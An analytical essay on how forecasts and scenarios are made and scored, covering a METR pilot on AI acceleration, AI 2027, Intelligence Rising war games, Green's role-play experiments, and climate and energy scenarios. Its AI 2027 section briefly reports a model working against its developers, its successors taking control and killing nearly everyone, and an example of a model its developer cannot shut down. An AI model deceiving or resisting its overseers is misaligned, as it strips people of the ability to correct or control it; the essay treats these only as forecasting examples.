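In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that applied conditional questions to AI's effect on its own development. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become three times as fast before 2029. More exactly, there would have to be a two-year period in which "effective compute" grew by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines bigger training runs with better algorithms, so if a developer uses twice the computing power and algorithms that need half as much, it has grown fourfold. Participants then answered again on the assumption that AI systems had reached certain results in tests of research ability. The medians were:

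| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap narrows from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concludes that observing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But that holds only if AI succeeds. Suppose both groups gave success a 20% chance. For their numbers to be consistent, the superforecasters' estimate would have to fall to 5.5% if AI didn't succeed, while the experts' would stay at about 20%, so the gap would widen to 14 points. Group medians need not follow this arithmetic exactly.

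Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, would not have changed either group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still be much more doubtful.

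The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to society. They considered four extreme events, among them a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within one year. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Part of the reason is that people interpreted the same condition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this.

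METR treats the results as suggestive because there were only eighteen participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts will also be hard to score. Someone has to run the month-long research tests to determine whether that condition has been met, and the measure of progress relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the economic value of old and new models.

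### Warnings that people act on

An author may publish a scenario hoping that readers will prevent it. AI 2027 splits into two endings late in 2027. By then the leading American company has evidence that its most capable model is working against its developers, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing to China. The model's successors take control, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the model, brings in outside researchers and builds successors that people can monitor. Humans stay in charge, but only a few of them hold power.

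Suppose governments do slow AI down and no disaster follows. An author could say that the warning worked, and a critic could say that there was never any danger. The outcome fits both claims. To make failure possible, the author has to state the policy assumption beforehand, for instance that until the end of 2029 no government halts the training of more capable models, and no leading company halts its own, for six months or longer. She then gives a probability for the harm on that assumption. The harm should be something that people will still be around to record, such as a developer admitting that for more than a week it could not shut down one of its own models. There are four possible results:

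| | The harm occurs | The harm doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody halts training** | Counts for the race ending | Counts against it |
| **Somebody halts training** | Counts against the slowdown ending | Counts for the slowdown ending; the race ending gets no score |

A single case is weak evidence about whether a probability was right, so "against" here means a poor score, not a refutation. But with the table, a poor score can't be excused by saying that something has changed since publication. A two-week pause, a new institute or a speech expressing concern would not meet the definition of a halt, so the race forecast would still count. Scorers need to establish only whether a halt occurred, not whether the scenario caused it.

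The author should also give a probability for the assumption itself. If she is 80% sure that nobody will halt training and somebody does, she gets a Brier score of 0.64 for that forecast, even though her forecast of the harm can no longer be scored. If she expects her scenario to make a halt more likely, she should lower the 80% before she publishes. Climate scientists generally estimate the warming that follows from each path of emissions but decline to say how likely the paths are.

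Publishing a scenario can also help make it come true. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that manufacturers felt they had to meet. A vivid story about a race with China might likewise persuade officials to race, and its author would then score well on events she helped cause.

Everything AI 2027 predicts before its two endings diverge can be graded, regardless of what the real counterparts of its committee decide. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, as its authors provisionally assume, the scenario's October 2027 corresponds to about August 2028. If a government halted training before then, events would match neither ending, and the authors would need to have said in advance which of their later claims they still stood by. If companies train increasingly capable models without a halt until the end of 2029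 and keep them under control, the race forecast gets a poor score, unless its authors had already chosen a later date.

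## Role-play and tabletop exercises as sources of forecasts

AI 2027 provides an ending for each choice open to its committee, whereas a tabletop exercise leaves such choices to its players. After dozens of games, the organisers can count how many ended in a treaty or a war. That count describes only the game, though it is easily mistaken for a real-world probability. But experiments with real disputes suggest that role-players can predict some decisions better than people who only think about them.

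### How a game of Intelligence Rising runs

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, look back on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states, the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn represents two years and runs roughly as follows:

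1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. It might blockade Taiwan, poach a rival's researchers or set up a joint safety institute.
3. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which.
4. All teams commit before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep their choices secret.
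5. The facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice, and tells the story of those two years.

The top of the technology tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a final dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

The facilitator has a lot of influence. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, he may demand an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress. After a treaty, he may ask each party in secret whether it will comply. Every second turn he rolls for the American presidency, taking into account circumstances such as unemployment.

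The AI Futures Project has its own tabletop exercise, which begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario. The authors decided what to take from them, so the scenario reflects their judgement of the exercises rather than a count of the outcomes.

### What the facilitators say they learned

The review's main lesson is that cooperation is hard. In the games, companies tell governments that safety matters and then neglect it as competition intensifies. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when one did, somebody usually cheated. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait, and no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

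These findings come from three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the review with a fourth colleague. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the review, each listed what he had noticed, and the group then sorted the lists into themes. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the game is meant to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks. They draw conclusions about the world from their observations but do not convert them into probabilities. Running the games made them worry much more about a war over AI. They also suggest that governments may lose interest in AI safety after an initial burst of action, because players sometimes did.

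However, some of the patterns follow from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and the review reports that governments react too slowly. It also finds that nationalisation is easier in China than in the United States, where the facilitator may demand the extra roll. The designers believed both claims before anyone played, though both may well be true of the real world.

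Other patterns may reflect who was playing. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most games took place in Britain, in the United States or online. The review's finding that "China" behaved more consistently than the American government and took safety at least as seriously therefore shows how mostly Western players, many of them already worried about AI, imagine the Chinese leadership. The facilitators also noticed that even American players had difficulty switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one.

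The game's designers made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to show players that such a pace was possible. They later found the pace surprisingly realistic. This counts in favour of the game but not of the designers' own forecasts, which were for slower progress.

### Why a share of games is not a probability

Suppose that a hundred games end with at least one team deploying the most advanced AI. One team does so in 40 games, two teams in another 40, and three in the remaining 20. Each team rolls separately for safety, as in Intelligence Rising, and the world comes to grief if any system is unsafe. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the expected share of games that end well is

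0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.54

so about 46% end in disaster. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to change one rule and leave everything else alone:

| Rule | Games ending in disaster |
|---|---|
| Each team rolls separately, with a 70% chance of safety | 46% |
| One roll decides for all teams, with a 70% chance of safety | 30% |
| Each team rolls separately, with an 80% chance of safety | 32% |

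The players do the same things in all three versions. Rolling separately for each company assumes that one company's system can fail while another's works, whereas a single roll assumes that the companies rely on the same safety methods and succeed or fail together. Playing more games cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth, because that depends on facts about AI.

Playing more games only gives a more precise estimate of how often the game ends in disaster. If 46% of games do, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points with 43 games and about three with a thousand. That share would be a probability of disaster in the real world only if the players chose as real leaders would, and the rules and the facilitator produced each consequence as often as it would really occur.

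Comparing versions of an exercise is more useful than measuring how often an outcome occurs in one version, because a comparison can show cause and effect. An organiser could randomly assign half the groups a treaty with strict inspections and the other half a treaty without them, then compare how often players cheat. A difference would show that inspections changed the behaviour of these players under these rules, although the effect may not carry over to governments.

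### Green's experiments with real conflicts

The main evidence that role-play can predict real decisions comes from the New Zealand researcher Kesten Green. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with the power company Contact Energy, which wanted to know how a new electricity market would behave after the government split up a competitor in 1999. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies. They ignored the results because they were so different from what they had expected, but one manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

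One manager's recollection is weak evidence, so Green compared three methods on six real conflicts, combining his own data with earlier results from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. Every participant received a description of a conflict and a list of possible decisions, including the one the real parties had made.

- **Unaided judges**, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely (207 forecasts).
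- **Game theorists** did the same, using their knowledge of the mathematics of strategic choice (99 forecasts from 21 people).
- **Role-players**, also mostly students, each received one role and read about it before they read about the conflict. They then met in groups and improvised, usually for up to an hour, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Each group's decision counted as one forecast (158 forecasts from 933 people).

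The percentages of correct forecasts were:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Companies, over a plan to cooperate on distribution | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Managers of a steel company, over an investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
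| A drug company's board, over a disputed drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses and their management, over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The role-players beat the unaided judges in every conflict and the game theorists in all but one. The exception was the drug company conflict, where only the board members, not the consumers, had roles. Without that case, the game theorists' average drops to 28%, about the same as chance.

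*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research. The role-players were right 62% of the time, the game theorists 31% and the students who used unaided judgement 32%. The game theorists no longer had the small lead over unaided judgement that they had in the earlier research, but the role-players still had a large one.

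### How much the experiments prove

The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In testing the gap between role-players and game theorists, Green treats every forecast as independent and finds that chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. But the 158 role-plays covered only six conflicts, so they can be checked against only six real decisions. If the two methods were equally good, role-play would still be more accurate in at least five of the six conflicts about 11% of the time. Role-play was more accurate than unaided judgement in all six, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

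The experiment also tests game theorists better than it tests game theory. Green wrote to 558 addresses and received usable predictions from 21 people. Eight of those who declined said their speciality did not suit the problems. Five economics students later rated the experts' explanations for evidence of game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Green replies that a manager who hires game theorists will get what game theorists actually do, which is reasonable if the aim is to choose an adviser.

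In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argues that the study design, if anything, favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play is probably larger than the measured one. However, he is not an independent reviewer, since his earlier work supplied 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the three methods.

Another objection is that most of the descriptions were written after the conflicts had ended, and a writer who knows the outcome may include the details that led to it. This could raise everyone's accuracy, but it would explain why role-players gained more only if acting out a conflict makes people notice such details. A real forecaster would also have to write the list of possible decisions herself, and might leave out the right one.

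Two groups of experienced negotiators and mediators played the nurses' dispute for an hour and a half without reaching an agreement. When asked how the talks would have ended, both chose the correct decision, and Green counted them as successful role-plays. Including them makes little difference to his total, but those two forecasts were partly judgements about an unfinished role-play.

### From a nurses' strike to an AI race

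Some decisions about AI resemble Green's conflicts. In the steel case, ten people with different responsibilities and interests had to agree on one large investment. The committee in AI 2027 has a similar task in deciding whether to keep using a suspect model. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* holds that role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to large changes. A negotiation between Washington and Beijing after an AI incident would fit that description fairly well.

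A whole game of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, has at least four parties, no list of permitted actions and a series of decisions, each of which changes the next. Even if role-players had an independent 64% chance of getting each of five successive decisions right, they would get all five right only about 11% of the time. Role-players also can't discover facts about technology. A student who plays a nurse may feel much as a nurse would about a low offer, but nothing a player does can reveal whether an AI system is safe, so the facilitator has to decide that by rolling dice.

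The ministry planning its AI inspectorate would therefore learn more from a narrower exercise. The ministry could describe one negotiation about sharing inspections, list four possible results, and have ten groups role-play it. If seven groups refuse to share, the ministry can treat 70% as a provisional forecast of refusal and score it once the real talks end. It would need many such negotiations to find out whether results that occur in 70% of role-plays also occur in about 70% of real cases. By Green's estimates, ten role-plays cost about as much as fifty hours of an expert's time, including forty hours to describe the conflict.

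### Asking for probabilities before and after a game

An organiser can also set aside a game's outcome and ask whether playing it makes people better forecasters. RAND, which had already combined forecasting with scenarios in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, released a paper on combining it with games in April 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026), a page on a public discussion site, the paper is about how the combination can improve decisions, learning and strategic assessment in American defence organisations.

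The problem is an old one at RAND. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, listed validation methods among the questions researchers still had to answer before games could serve as forecasts. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, wrote that "gaming is not a solution method" and that a good game produces understanding. If that understanding is real, it should improve at least some of the players' predictions.

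To test this, the ministry could give its officials thirty questions about the real world, with resolution criteria, on the morning of a game and again in the evening. A second group, chosen at random from the same officials, would answer the same questions twice but spend the day reading briefing papers. Once the questions have resolved, the average Brier scores might look like this (again with invented numbers):

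| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Readers | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Without the readers for comparison, the ministry would conclude that the game had worked, even though the briefing papers did at least as well. The morning forecasts are also useful for comparison, because a player whose partner broke a treaty that afternoon may become too pessimistic about treaties in general.

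Players could also forecast one another's moves before the facilitator reveals them. Those questions resolve within minutes, so one day can produce dozens of scores, but a good score may only reflect how well a player knows her colleagues.

RAND has experience scoring probabilistic forecasts. From 2024 to 2026, it ran a public platform on which several thousand people gave probabilities for political and technological events, and it lists accuracy scores and calibration measures among the products of its forecasting work. The research on Intelligence Rising and Green's research on conflicts used neither. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worked from facilitators' notes and memories, and Green asked people to pick one decision from a list, so his published scores are hit rates. Neither body of work can show whether playing an AI game improves the calibration of a person's later forecasts.

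## Climate and energy scenarios that were later read as forecasts

Climate scientists and energy analysts have published scenarios without probabilities for decades, so there is a record of how readers use them. Both groups said their scenarios were not predictions, but many readers used them as predictions.

### Forty scenarios without probabilities

Climate models need figures for future greenhouse gas emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, published a new set of emissions scenarios in 2000. Six modelling teams produced 40 scenarios from four storylines, called A1, A2, B1 and B2. The world emits 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100 in one A2 scenario and 5.2 billion in one B1 scenario. The IPCC's *The Main Characteristics of the Four SRES Storylines and Scenario Families* calls all 40 "equally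 valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

With these emissions, climate models projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. The top of the previous range was 3.5°C. According to IPCC (2007), the new range caused controversy, partly because some routes to high emissions, such as fast growth in both income and population, seemed less likely than others.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that users without probabilities would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. He wanted experts to supply the probabilities because, according to the IPCC's summary of his argument, they can at least use established techniques to control the known biases in such judgements. John Reilly and colleagues agreed and offered a 90% range of 1.1 to 4.5°C.

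Schneider's prediction about users came true that same year, when the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a warming range of 1.7 to 4.9°C that they had calculated by treating 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review for the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that many later users did something similar, by counting scenarios or by spreading probability evenly over the whole range.

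The probability you get from counting scenarios depends on how they are grouped. The IPCC sorted its 40 scenarios into six groups, three of which belong to the A1 storyline. Weighting the six groups equally gives A1 a 50% chance, while weighting the four storylines equally gives it 25%. The teams had split A1 in three to show different energy technologies, so the number of A1 groups isn't evidence of how likely A1 is.

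Other users ignored most of the scenarios in a set. The IPCC published six scenarios in 1992, and nearly all later analyses used only one or two of them. It highlighted six from its 2000 set, and most analyses used two or three of those. *Global-Change Scenarios* also describes the well-known problem that users given three scenarios pick the middle one and treat it as a confident projection. To avoid this, many developers publish an even number of scenarios.

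All this supports Schneider's diagnosis more than his remedy, because people can misuse probabilities too. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, warn that officials will believe whichever expert probabilities suit their own values, and will take any published distribution for a true description of the future. But readers can make the same mistake with a range that has no probability attached, by assuming that it contains everything that can happen. An expert who gives the range a 90% probability at least tells them that the outcome should fall outside it one time in ten.

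### Whether human choices can have probabilities

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC scenarios, answered Schneider in *Nature* with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They held that scientists should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely. Scientists can derive the probability of a natural event from repeated measurements or well-tested laws. But emissions in 2100 depend on decisions about families, fuels and taxes that people have yet to make, and scientists have no law or measurement from which to predict those decisions. On this view, a probability for an emissions path resembles the probabilities physicists use but lacks their basis in measurements or laws.

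The distinction between natural unknowns and human choices is less sharp than it seems. One of the main natural unknowns is climate sensitivity, the amount the Earth eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Nobody can run that experiment repeatedly, and the IPCC's lead authors cited the difficulty of agreeing on a range for it as one reason for not giving probabilities. Yet demographers routinely publish probabilities for population, and economists do so for growth, although *Global-Change Scenarios* finds that such projections are rare or poor for technological innovation. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters also predicted political decisions, which are human choices, and the organisers could measure their accuracy.

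So human choices can have probabilities, at least over short periods. The objection that they can't is stronger over a century, because nobody has a long record of scored hundred-year forecasts. A forecaster who knows little can give a wider range, but at some point the range becomes too wide to help anyone, and the dispute is then about whether the forecast is useful enough to publish.

A better argument for treating human choices differently is that the people making a choice can't use a probability for it in the same way as everyone else. An engineer designing a harbour wall has no influence on world emissions, so she can use a probability for a climate treaty as she would for any other uncertain event. But suppose analysts leave out the high-emissions futures because they expect a strict treaty. If the diplomats negotiating the treaty see only the mild futures that remain and conclude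 that no strict treaty is necessary, their conclusion assumes that they will decide the opposite. *Global-Change Scenarios* therefore recommends keeping extreme emissions in scenario sets meant for people who decide on emission cuts, while planners of harbours and reservoirs may reasonably drop them. The diplomats need forecasts that are conditional on each policy.

Some researchers also worry that publishing a probability would change the behaviour it describes. *Global-Change Scenarios* argues that, for global emissions, this would happen only if scenarios strongly influenced their users and those users strongly influenced the world's emissions. It is also hard to see why only scenarios with probabilities would have this effect.

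*Global-Change Scenarios* finds the case for assigning probabilities strongest when a set of scenarios mainly projects one or a few quantities, and weakest when the scenarios are complex narratives. The IPCC's 2000 set began as narratives but became mainly a set of emissions projections. Its developers rejected probabilities because they were writing storylines, but they then spent most of their effort on the emissions figures, and with few exceptions users took the figures and ignored the stories. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) sets out a method for doing so.

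### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The next generation of scenarios consisted of four pathways, each named after the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the Earth would be trapping in 2100. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) describes the highest, RCP8.5, as a world in which governments adopt no new policies to cut emissions, technology develops slowly, population grows, and greenhouse gas emissions reach three times today's level by 2100. RCP8.5 was developed as a high-emissions scenario, but the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientists and journalists widely called it "business as usual".

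The label "business as usual" led people to read RCP8.5, an exploratory scenario, as a prediction. It suggests what will happen if everyone carries on as before, whereas RCP8.5 combined an absence of climate policy with several other assumptions that all raise emissions. In a 2020 *Nature* commentary, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called the label misleading. The climatologist Michael Mann, who objected to the commentary on the day it appeared, wrote that Hausfather had argued a month earlier that continuing as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, when people typically cited 3 to 5°C (Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*). Another climatologist, Gavin Schmidt, did not object to dropping the term but did not think that doing so would be very substantive (Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*).

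Christopher Schwalm and two co-authors argued that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions were tracking RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters replied that two lower scenarios from a newer set fitted near-term emissions much better. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) insisted that RCP8.5 was "neither problematic nor misleading". Even a perfect fit up to 2020 would have provided little support for calling RCP8.5 the expected path to 2100, because it differs from other scenarios mostly in later decades, when its emissions triple.

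In April 2026 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues published the emissions scenarios for the next IPCC report. They left out the previous set's highest emissions, those of SSP5-8.5 (the successor to RCP8.5), which they said "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emission trends. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the new highest scenario, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. Even in the new lowest scenario, warming exceeds 1.5°C. Van Vuuren told Harvey (2026), in *The worst case climate scenario is gone*, that the loss of the best case leaves the world "in a much worse situation" than 15 years ago.

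*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that President Trump wrote that the United Nations had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He was mistaken about RCP8.5, which had no probability attached and assumed that governments would adopt no climate policy. Because they did adopt some, events can't show what would have happened without it. The scenario's assumption of slow technological progress has held up badly, though climate policies helped make renewable energy cheaper. People who presented RCP8.5 as the expected future did make a prediction, which van Vuuren's team judged to be a bad one.

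The choice of baseline also determines how much credit climate policy gets. In the same post, Hausfather and his co-authors compare the new medium scenario with two accounts of where the world was heading. If it was heading for RCP8.5, progress on policy and technology has reduced expected warming by 1.7°C. If it was heading for about 3.5°C, the average of the scenarios without new climate policy, the reduction is 0.7°C. They prefer the second figure but admit that nobody knows which path the world would have taken.

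An extreme scenario can be misread much sooner than this. In 2003 consultants at the Global Business Network wrote one for a planning office in the Pentagon, to show how bad abrupt climate change could be. In the scenario, Europe cools by 6°F by 2020, and shortages produce 400 million migrants. The consultants acknowledged that this pushed the limits of plausibility. The planning office had asked for a worst case and understood that this was one. A few weeks after the report's release, the London *Observer* claimed to have obtained it secretly, and used it to attack American climate policy. *Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that readers may overestimate the chance of such a scenario because it is vivid and because they assume that its writers would have left it out if they thought it unlikely.

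### Solar power and the assumption of fixed policies

Robinson, who reviewed a draft of *Global-Change Scenarios*, traces the non-probabilistic approach to the 1970s, when energy analysts developed it in deliberate opposition to the forecasting that dominated their field. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, also says in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that its scenarios are not forecasts. For years its central scenario assumed that governments would carry out only the policies they had adopted or announced.

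The central scenario in the 2010 edition of the World Energy Outlook put global solar capacity at about 180 gigawatts in 2024. Capacity reached that level in early 2015, and by the end of 2024 it was more than ten times as high. Through most of the 2010s, new editions started from the higher level but tended to show yearly installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising.

The agency can answer that governments introduced new support for solar power, so the scenario's condition failed. This is a fair defence against part of the error. To find out how large a part, a scorer could run the agency's old model again with the policies that governments actually adopted. With invented numbers for one year:

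| | Solar capacity |
|---|---|
| Original scenario | 200 gigawatts |
| Same model, with the policies later adopted | 300 gigawatts |
| Actual capacity | 600 gigawatts |

New policies would explain 100 of the missing 400 gigawatts. The other 300 would come from the model's assumptions about factors like the price of panels and how fast companies can install them. The agency could not blame those assumptions on governments. The division is imperfect because governments support solar power more readily when panels are cheap. A simpler check is to score only the first year or two of each edition, before many new policies can take effect.

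A fixed-policy scenario can fairly be scored on what it claims would happen under those policies, but not on its failure to foresee new ones. An investor who used the scenario as a forecast can be scored on that failure too, because she was betting on the actual total. Once several editions had proved too low, she could have improved her forecasts by raising each new edition's figure.

### Coverage and the price of a wide range

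A set of scenarios without probabilities can still pass or fail one test, coverage, which is whether what happened lies within the range the set spans. Gary Dolphin, a manager at National Grid, which then ran Britain's electricity network, claimed this coverage for the company's scenarios in 2014. *The Scenario Culture* quotes him as saying that they "collectively define an envelope within which the true future lies".

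A set of scenarios can be made to cover the outcome by making its range wide enough. A range of zero to a million gigawatts for solar capacity in 2050 will include the actual figure, but it is too wide to be useful. Covering the range of earlier studies is not much of an achievement either, because many of those studies copied their inputs from a few prominent scenarios. The IPCC deliberately left out what it called "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, so it did not intend its set to cover everything.

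Checking separately whether each quantity falls within a scenario set's range can also miss a failure. A set might have one scenario with 3 AI developers and 5% of firms using AI, and another with 300 developers and 60% of firms using AI. If 3 developers end up supplying 60% of firms, both numbers fall within the set's ranges, but neither scenario describes that outcome.

Statisticians deal with the problem of width by charging for it. Suppose a forecaster gives a range from l to u that she is 80% sure will contain the true value. Her interval score is

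(u − l) + 10 × (distance from the range to the outcome)

and lower is better. The distance is zero if the outcome lies inside the range. Take two forecasters who give 80% ranges for the number of organisations that will have trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2029. One says 8 to 20, the other 2 to 60:

| Actual number | Score for 8 to 20 | Score for 2 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
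| 15 | 12 | 58 |
| 24 | 52 | 58 |
| 30 | 112 | 58 |
| 70 | 512 | 158 |

If the answer is 15, both ranges contain it, but the narrow one scores far better. If the answer is 24, the narrow range misses but still scores slightly better, because it misses by little and is much more informative. If the answer is 30, the wide range scores better.

With a multiplier of ten, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her true 80% range. Raising the top of the range by one always adds one point to her penalty, but removes ten if the number turns out higher still. This is worthwhile as long as she thinks the chance of that is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so her best range leaves a 10% chance outside each end.

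For other levels of confidence, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability the forecaster assigns to values outside the range. At 98% confidence the multiplier is 100, so if the answer were 30, the narrow range would score 1,012. A scorer therefore can't apply the interval score to a published scenario set until its authors say how confident they are in the range. Critics asked the IPCC whether the 40 scenarios spanned 90% of the probability, 99%, or all of it. Taken literally, Dolphin's envelope assigns no probability to values outside it, which makes the penalty for a miss infinite.

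### Ranges for AI scenario sets

The climate record suggests that if a set of AI scenarios carries no probabilities, some users will weight the scenarios equally and others will pick two or three of them. The British health department has already kept only three of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios. If a set includes an extreme scenario, someone will probably present it as the expected future. None of the climate sources records how often users made each of these errors, so they can't show how common the errors will be with AI.

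An author can make some of the errors less likely by giving ranges, with a level of confidence, for the few numbers that readers are likely to take from the scenario set. Suitable quantities are ones that somebody already measures, such as the computing power behind the largest training run, the number of organisations above a given threshold, the revenue of AI companies, or the share of firms that use AI. The office's 1-to-5 scores for how widely the ability to build advanced AI is spread are unsuitable, because nobody can look up in 2030 whether the world scored a 2 or a 3. The office would have to say, for instance, how many developers make a 3.

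When one of these numbers depends heavily on policy, a minister setting that policy needs a separate range for each option, while a hospital manager buying AI software needs only one range.

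## Judging exploratory scenarios by their use in decisions

Many planners would not give even a range for the number of AI developers, because they don't want anyone to judge their scenarios by accuracy. They think a scenario succeeds if it leads to a better decision, even if nothing in it happens. The ministry's story about a leaked model might prompt an official to ask who has the legal power to inspect a stolen copy. If nobody does, the ministry has found a gap that exists whether or not a model leaks in 2029.

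*Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper 2022) argues, as Wack did at Shell, that prediction fails when people need it most. National security officials need it most when they have many options, the systems involved are complex, and the uncertainties are hard to express as probabilities. Analysts then spend their effort working out which assumptions about the future are most likely to be true, and only indirectly address what to do. *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (Wright and Goodwin) calls predictability low when nobody can produce well-calibrated probabilities, or when nobody can measure whether the probabilities are calibrated. Forecasts about AI in the 2030s meet at least the second condition, since none of them has resolved.

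### Choosing a policy that does tolerably in every scenario

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND, a method in which analysts start with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails.

1. Officials and analysts agree on the aims, the available policies, the uncertainties, and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Nobody has to say how likely any combination is.
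3. The analysts look for what the failures have in common. They might find that a small inspectorate fails whenever there are more than thirty developers and governments don't share inspections. This description becomes a scenario, so the scenarios come out of the analysis and don't have to go into it.
4. They redesign the policy to cover the weakness and run it again.
5. Officials compare the remaining policies and ask how likely the bad futures would have to be before a different policy was better.

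The ministry can do a small version by hand, with the four scenarios on its grid. As before, a large inspectorate costs £50 million more than a small one, and saves £500 million only if developers multiply and each government inspects alone. A third policy is to build a small inspectorate and pay for a reserve of trained staff who can start within weeks. These invented figures are total costs in £ million, including damage:

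| | Few developers, shared inspections | Few developers, separate inspections | Many developers, shared inspections | Many developers, separate inspections | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 90 | 120 | 700 | 450 |
| Large | 110 | 140 | 170 | 250 | 50 |
| Small with reserve | 75 | 105 | 135 | 280 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's cost and that of the cheapest policy in the same scenario. The reserve is never the cheapest policy, but it never costs over £30 million more than the cheapest, so a ministry that wants to limit its regret would choose it. The experts in the transport workshops run by Phadnis and colleagues used a simpler criterion. They called an investment robust if it was useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none.

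A minister who wants to minimize expected cost would also choose the reserve if she gives the last scenario a probability between about 3% and 54%. Two advisers who put it at 5% and 50% can agree on the policy even though they disagree greatly about the future, which is the best argument for leaving out precise probabilities.

### When only one scenario justifies the cost

The reserve is attractive because it is cheap. Another example is an emergency system that can shut down every large data centre in the country, which costs £200 million. It would prevent £5 billion of damage if a developer lost control of a model, but it is useless in every other scenario, and building only half of it would not help.

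The ministry's largest regret is £4.8 billion if it doesn't build the system and £200 million if it does. If it follows a rule of minimising its largest regret, it will therefore build the system, however improbable the loss of control is. Under the same rule, it would also build a safeguard against the next disaster somebody thought of, and thirty such safeguards would cost £6 billion. Building the system reduces expected cost only if the scenario's probability is above 4%, so the ministry again needs to judge probability, if only to decide whether the scenario belongs on the list.

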